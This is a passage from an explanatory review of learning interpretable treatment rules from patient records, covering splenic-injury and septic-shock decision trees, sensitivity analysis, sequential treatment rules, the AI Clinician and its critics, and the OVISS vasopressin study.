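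| Below 70 | Shock index 1.551 or above, transfusion within an hour | Remove the spleen |
| 70 or above | Injury grade 4 or 5 | Embolize |
| 70 or above | Injury grade 1 to 3, shock index 1.181 or above | Embolize |
| 70 or above | Injury grade 1 to 3, shock index below 1.181 | Observe |

Panossian and colleagues learned the trees from half of the patients and evaluated them on the other half, fitting separate outcome and propensity models to each half. This is a much cleaner test than the one in the aortic-valve study. Estimated mortality was 18.4% for patients with very low blood pressure, compared with an actual 36.5%, and 5.0% for the others, compared with an actual 7.6%. The researchers did not compare the trees with giving everyone the same treatment or test them on another database.

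A halving of mortality is reason for suspicion. Surgeons can see at once that the first tree contradicts current guidelines, which call for immediate surgery for patients with blood pressure this unstable. The tree assigns embolization to about three-quarters of these patients, whereas doctors in the registry embolized 6%.

The evidence for doing so is thin. In the training data, 273 patients had very low blood pressure and a shock index below 1.551, and only 21 of them had an embolization. Three of those 21 (14%) died. With so few patients, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%.

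Those 21 patients were probably also unusual. An embolization takes time to arrange, so a patient has to survive long enough to have one. Someone who bled to death before any procedure could begin would count as "observed", which makes observation look more dangerous than it is. The held-out half can't correct this, because both halves include patients who died before doctors could treat them.

The septic-shock study has a milder version of this problem. Its researchers classified patients by the drugs they received in the first three hours but counted deaths from the start, so patients who died early were more likely to be classified as having had norepinephrine alone. When the researchers counted only deaths after the third hour, the estimated benefit of epinephrine fell from 9.7 points to 8.7, and its 95% interval then included zero.

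### What a printed tree leaves out

None of these trees shows how many patients in each leaf received the recommended treatment, so a leaf based on 21 embolizations looks the same as one based on 2,000. Researchers can easily fix this by printing the number of patients on each treatment next to every leaf. Stoumpou and colleagues report these numbers in a table.

Unmeasured confounding is harder to spot because it involves characteristics that are missing from the data. The splenic-injury registry doesn't record whether a CT scan showed active bleeding, which would strongly influence a surgeon's choice. A surgeon reading the tree might notice the omission, but nobody could tell from the tree whether or how the missing information would change a recommendation.

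Langevin describes a related gap. Doctors often know that a drug is unsafe for a patient and avoid it without recording why. A learned rule could then recommend the drug to those patients. A readable rule has an advantage here because a doctor who knows about the danger can see that the rule doesn't account for it.

A familiar variable can also depend on the doctor and hospital as well as the patient. The first splenic-injury tree splits patients by whether they had a blood transfusion within an hour of arrival, which partly reflects how badly the doctor thought they were bleeding and how quickly the hospital could supply blood. The first split in the septic-shock tree has the same problem, since the earlier dose depends partly on how readily a doctor increases it. Equally ill patients would therefore end up in different leaves at hospitals with different habits.

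The shock index is ambiguous in another way. At a systolic pressure of 65, an index below 1.551 means a heart rate below about 101. Such a patient may be bleeding less than others with the same pressure, but a slow pulse with very low blood pressure can also be a sign of a spinal injury or of a heart that is about to stop, and the tree's recommendation is the same in all three cases.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

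One common form of sensitivity analysis is the E-value. Let RR be the ratio of the two death rates, with the larger on top. Then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the first septic-shock database, estimated mortality was 46.7% with norepinephrine alone and 37.0% with added epinephrine. The ratio is 1.26, which gives an E-value of about 1.8. To explain the whole difference, a hidden characteristic would have to be linked to both the choice of drug and the risk of death by a risk ratio of at least 1.8, beyond what the researchers adjusted for. A confounder with weaker links to both could explain only part of it.

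Zhang and colleagues report an E-value of 2.19 for epinephrine in patients on low doses, and say that no measured characteristic had an association that strong. But this value applies only to the best estimate. The 95% interval includes no effect, so its E-value is 1.00, the lowest possible, and chance alone could explain the result. For vasopressin, the E-value for the estimate was only 1.24, so even a weak confounder could account for it.

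An E-value also applies to a single comparison between two treatments, whereas a tree makes a separate comparison in each leaf. A confounder too weak to overturn the average effect could still reverse the recommendation in a leaf where the two treatments have nearly equal effects.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) accounts for hidden confounding while learning the rule. The analyst first picks a baseline, such as current practice, and a number Λ. The method assumes that a patient's true odds of treatment, given everything the doctor knew, differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor of Λ. It then chooses the rule that does best against the baseline under the least favourable set of weights this assumption allows.

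In an invented example, every patient in a leaf has an estimated 50% chance of being treated. Of the treated patients, 80% survived, compared with 70% of the untreated. The baseline is to treat nobody. Each patient normally has a weight of 2, but if Λ is 1.5, the weight can be anywhere between 1.67 and 2.5. The worst case for treatment gives the larger weight to treated patients who died and untreated patients who survived.

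| Λ | Lowest survival with treatment | Highest survival without it | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.0% | 70.0% | +10.0 points |
| 1.2 | 76.9% | 73.7% | +3.2 points |
| 1.5 | 72.7% | 77.8% | −5.1 points |

The method would recommend treatment if Λ is 1.2 but keep the baseline if it is 1.5. Kallus and Zhou proved that, if Λ is large enough to cover the true confounding, the learned rule will do no worse than the baseline, apart from errors that shrink as the data grow. This guarantee can apply to an interpretable rule, such as a weighted sum of characteristics.

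A large Λ makes the method cautious, so it may keep current practice for nearly everyone, including patients who would have benefited from a change. But the guarantee may not hold if Λ is small. Analysts can roughly gauge a sensible Λ by leaving out a measured characteristic, such as age, and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. However, they can't tell from the records whether a hidden characteristic matters more than any of the measured ones.

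## Rules for treatment that is adjusted over time

The septic-shock tree assigns each patient a drug combination once. But intensive care doctors adjust doses every few hours, and a rheumatologist may change a patient's drug several times over a few years. Such care requires a sequence of treatment rules, one for each decision, which statisticians call a dynamic treatment regime.

Each rule in the sequence can use everything recorded up to that point, including earlier treatments and how the patient responded. With 20 measurements per visit, a patient has 200 measurements and nine past treatments by the tenth decision. A readable rule can use only a short summary of this history. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025), models that used the latest values and a few simple aggregates of the past predicted doctors' choices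 about as well as black-box models. But a summary that predicts what doctors do may omit something that affects which treatment is best.

The assumptions behind learning from records also become more demanding because, as Wang and Tom explain, they must hold at every stage. Each available treatment must have some chance of being chosen after every history that occurs, and an unrecorded reason for any one decision can bias the result.

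### Learning backwards from the last decision

An early treatment can change which later treatments are possible. Suppose drug A cures 50 of every 100 patients and drug B cures 40. Drug A also affects the kidneys in a way that rules out B afterwards, so patients A doesn't cure can only take drug C, which cures a fifth of them. Patients B doesn't cure can still take A, which cures half of them.

| First drug | Cured by it | Second drug | Cured by it | Total cured |
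|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | C | 10 of 50 | 60 |
| B | 40 of 100 | A | 30 of 60 | 70 |

An analyst who looked only at the first stage would choose A and cure ten fewer patients.

To find the better sequence, analysts start with the last decision and work backwards. Let H₁ and H₂ be a patient's history before the first and second decisions, and let A₁ and A₂ be the treatments. The most common method, Q-learning, fits two models:

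$$Q_2(h_2,a_2)=E[\,Y\mid H_2=h_2,\,A_2=a_2\,]$$

$$Q_1(h_1,a_1)=E\big[\max_{a} Q_2(H_2,a)\mid H_1=h_1,\,A_1=a_1\big]$$

The first model predicts the final outcome under each second treatment, so the analyst can find the best choice for every history. The analyst then replaces each patient's actual outcome with the one predicted under that choice, and fits the other model to these new values. In the example, patients who took B and then C count as if they had taken B and then A, so a doctor's poor second choice does not make B look worse.

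Wang and Tom apply this to 500 simulated people with one measurement before each decision. The learned rules are to treat at the first decision if the measurement is below 204 and at the second if it is below 312.

However, a linear model of the first stage will usually be wrong even if the linear model of the second stage is right. If the effect of the second treatment is a straight line that crosses zero, the gain from choosing well is flat where the treatment would do harm, because the doctor withholds it, and rises where it helps. Wang and Tom show that this bend makes the correct first-stage model highly nonlinear.

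### A list or a tree at every stage

Analysts can require a readable rule at each stage, as they can for a single decision. The later list algorithm that Zhang and co-authors published in 2018 learns a decision list for the last stage, then works backwards, learning another for each earlier stage. Wang and Tom also mention methods that produce trees.

Several short rules can be hard to follow together. Three trees of depth two have 12 leaves in total but 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes through them. A reader can't tell in advance which route a patient will take, because the answers at the second stage depend on how the patient responds to the first treatment.

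The early rules also depend on the later ones. On its own, "Start with drug B" looks like a mistake because A cures more patients. If a ward started with B but then gave C, which again cured a fifth of the remaining patients, only 52 patients would recover in total, fewer than if the ward had started with A. A committee therefore has to review the sequence as a whole.

When doctors make decisions every hour, a separate rule for each decision is impractical. Researchers usually learn one rule and apply it at every step, using a summary of the patient's current condition. They then assume that the patient's future depends only on this summary and the next treatment, which is called the Markov assumption. It fails if, for example, the summary includes only current blood pressure, and two patients have the same reading but one is improving and the other is getting worse.

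### How few patients followed the new rule

If a new rule agrees with past doctors half the time at each of ten steps, and agreement at one step is unrelated to agreement at the next, only 1 patient in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 received the recommended treatment throughout. A database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten of them. Propensity weighting multiplies the weights from all the steps, so each of these ten patients would have a weight of about 1,000, and all other patients would have a weight of zero.

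Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that this happens unless the new rule is very similar to what doctors already do. The effective sample size measures how bad the problem is. If $w_i$ is the weight of patient i, it equals

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the actual number of patients when all the weights are equal. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, it is about four.

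*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an extreme case from a stroke registry, in which 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6 for one learned rule and the largest weight was nearly a quadrillion. With so few matching patients, a doubly robust estimate relies mostly on its outcome model.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Much of the debate over flexible rules for repeated decisions concerns the AI Clinician, the sepsis model used in the experiments on doctors described earlier. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed the model with records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston and divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm used 48 variables to assign each step to one of 750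 states. Combining five levels of fluids with five of vasopressors gave 25 possible treatments.

The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. These frequencies define a simulation that a computer can use to work out the best treatment for each state. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which learns the sequence of actions that leads to the highest total reward. Here the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

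The rule had an estimated value of 84.5 on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the rule recommended.

The estimated value of 84.5 is implausibly high. Komorowski and colleagues discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a patient with a full 18-step record scores about 84 if they survive and about −84 if they die. Hospital mortality in these data was 16.4%, which gives an average of about 57, in line with the doctors' estimated value. An average of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The estimate is most likely this high because a few survivors received most of the weight. The comparison of doses is also weak evidence, because the sickest patients tend to get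 the largest doses, so their doses can be furthest from the recommendation.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed another warning sign in the original results. A rule that gave nobody any fluids or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors did. They attribute this to the weighting, which counts a death very little against a new rule if that rule would have treated the patient differently. A rule can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients, who may die despite treatment.

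The four-hour steps may also mislead the model. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step, so the record shows a normal average pressure and a dose of the drug. The model could then learn that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors.

Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the AI Clinician using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for hours while the rebuilt model recommended no treatment. They did not have the original code and used one-hour steps, so the original system might have made a different recommendation for this patient.

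They also dispute the claim that the AI Clinician's decisions are interpretable. Komorowski and colleagues based this claim on a ranking of the variables that best predicted when the rule would give each drug, and found the ranking medically sensible. The ranking doesn't explain any individual dose, and a printed table of all 750 states would mean little to a doctor.

A newer sepsis model seems to have a similar weakness in hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), the model's estimated value was 2.97 points above the doctors' for 6,928 held-out patients. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it was 2.98 points below. This shortfall could be due to chance, but the difference between these patients and the others was statistically significant.

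The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases, for which a panel of experts had rated every treatment. The model's single recommendation was optimal 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw it chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often improved on it by choosing a treatment close to it.

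### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), studied a much simpler choice. Every hour, their rule recommends whether a patient on norepinephrine should start vasopressin. They learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table shows the results for the outside hospitals, with medians in every row but the first.

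| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, with a 95% interval from 9% to 27%.

To make the rule easier to inspect, the researchers calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each of the patient's characteristics contributed to a recommendation. The most important characteristics were the time since shock began, a score for organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. From these values and the table, doctors can get the general idea of the rule, which is to start vasopressin earlier and in more patients. They cannot get thresholds to apply at the bedside or tell which 13% of patients the rule leaves out.

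OVISS compared the learned rule with three readable ones, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. All three were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' choices. But Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that these thresholds are not clinically relevant because they start the drug too late. They suggest starting it when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.25 µg/kg/min, when lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L, or six hours after shock begins. Without a comparison with such rules, nobody can tell how much benefit would be lost by using a sensible one-line rule instead of the learned one.

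Since the learned rule gives vasopressin to nearly everyone, another natural alternative to compare it with is starting vasopressin early in all patients. One of the study's checks tested a similar strategy, starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, whatever the patient's condition, and found no significant association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.30). At face value, this favours choosing the hour for each patient. However, Kalimouttou and colleagues had included this strategy as a treatment that should have no effect, which is hard to justify if earlier vasopressin saves lives.

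The result also depends on how the researchers scored outcomes. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care clinicians, lists −20 points for death, +1 for each hour survived, and small bonuses for improvements such as lower lactate. Without the bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the components equally, or used two-hour time steps, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

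Hidden confounding could also explain the finding. The E-value is 1.46 for the estimate and about 1.27 for the end of the interval closest to no effect. Murray and colleagues note that the model left out the source of infection and the timing of antibiotics. They also consider the benefit larger than expected, because pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

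A trial now under way will test part of OVISS's findings, but not the OVISS rule itself. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switch, in random order, between two thresholds for adding vasopressin. Doctors are advised to add it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine in some periods, and 0.4 in others. Both are one-line rules that a doctor can memorise. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, but no randomised trial of it appears to have reported results.

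### Recommending what most doctors do

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) avoid the shortage of matching patients by keeping the new rule close to current practice. They learn a readable model of what doctors do, then recommend the treatment doctors most often choose for each kind of patient.

A single tree does this badly for chronic diseases, because most patients simply stay on their current drug. The tree splits on the previous drug and then repeats the same questions in each branch. Matsson and colleagues instead use one tree for whether the doctor changes the treatment and another for what the doctor changes it to. (A third covers the first prescription.) If c is the probability of a change and q(a) is the probability of choosing treatment a when there is one, then

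$$p(a)=\begin{cases}1-c & \text{if } a \text{ is the current treatment}\\ c\,q(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose doctors change the drug for 20% of the patients in a group, and 60% of those who switch get drug B. The model then assigns a probability of 80% to the current drug and 12% to B, so the rule recommends no change.

For rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, these trees predicted doctors' choices better than a neural network that used the full history. For sepsis, the network was slightly better.

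Matsson and colleagues tested several rules on held-out patients from an arthritis registry (1,565 patients in total) and a sepsis database (11,482 in total). For arthritis, a rule's value is 10 minus a disease activity score, averaged over visits. For sepsis, it ranges from −100 if everyone dies to +100 if everyone survives.

| Rule | Arthritis value | Effective sample | Sepsis value | Effective sample |
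|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Any of the three commonest | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three commonest | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning rules | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The last row shows why the effective sample size matters. Choosing fluids and vasopressors at random every four hours would apparently cut mortality from about 14% to 1%, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The estimates for reinforcement learning are not much better supported, so they can't show whether the flexible rules are better or worse than the readable ones.

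The estimates for the most common treatments are more stable. In arthritis, the rule lowered disease activity by an estimated 1.8 points per visit. In sepsis, allowing any of the three most common treatments, in the proportions doctors use them, raised the value by 3.5 points, which corresponds to 1.8 fewer deaths per hundred patients. Choosing the treatment with the best past outcomes appeared to do even better, but so few patients matched that rule that the gain may be noise.

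Confounding may account for part of the arthritis result. For the largest group of patients, doctors had a less than 7% chance of changing the treatment at any visit, so the most common choice was to continue. Patients who stay on a drug are often those for whom it works. If the groups defined by the trees don't fully capture how well a patient is doing, the rule will look better than it is, because its recommendations match the treatment of patients who would have done well anyway.

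Staying close to practice also limits what the rule can improve. It can reduce differences between doctors, but if most of them make the same mistake, it will recommend that mistake to the rest. Such a rule could not have recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, as OVISS did, when doctors gave it to 31%. In arthritis, if doctors are generally too slow to change a failing drug, the rule will be too slow as well. Matsson and colleagues raised the probability of a change by up to 50 percentage points. Estimated disease activity fell in most versions, but the estimates became much noisier as the rule moved away from what doctors had done.
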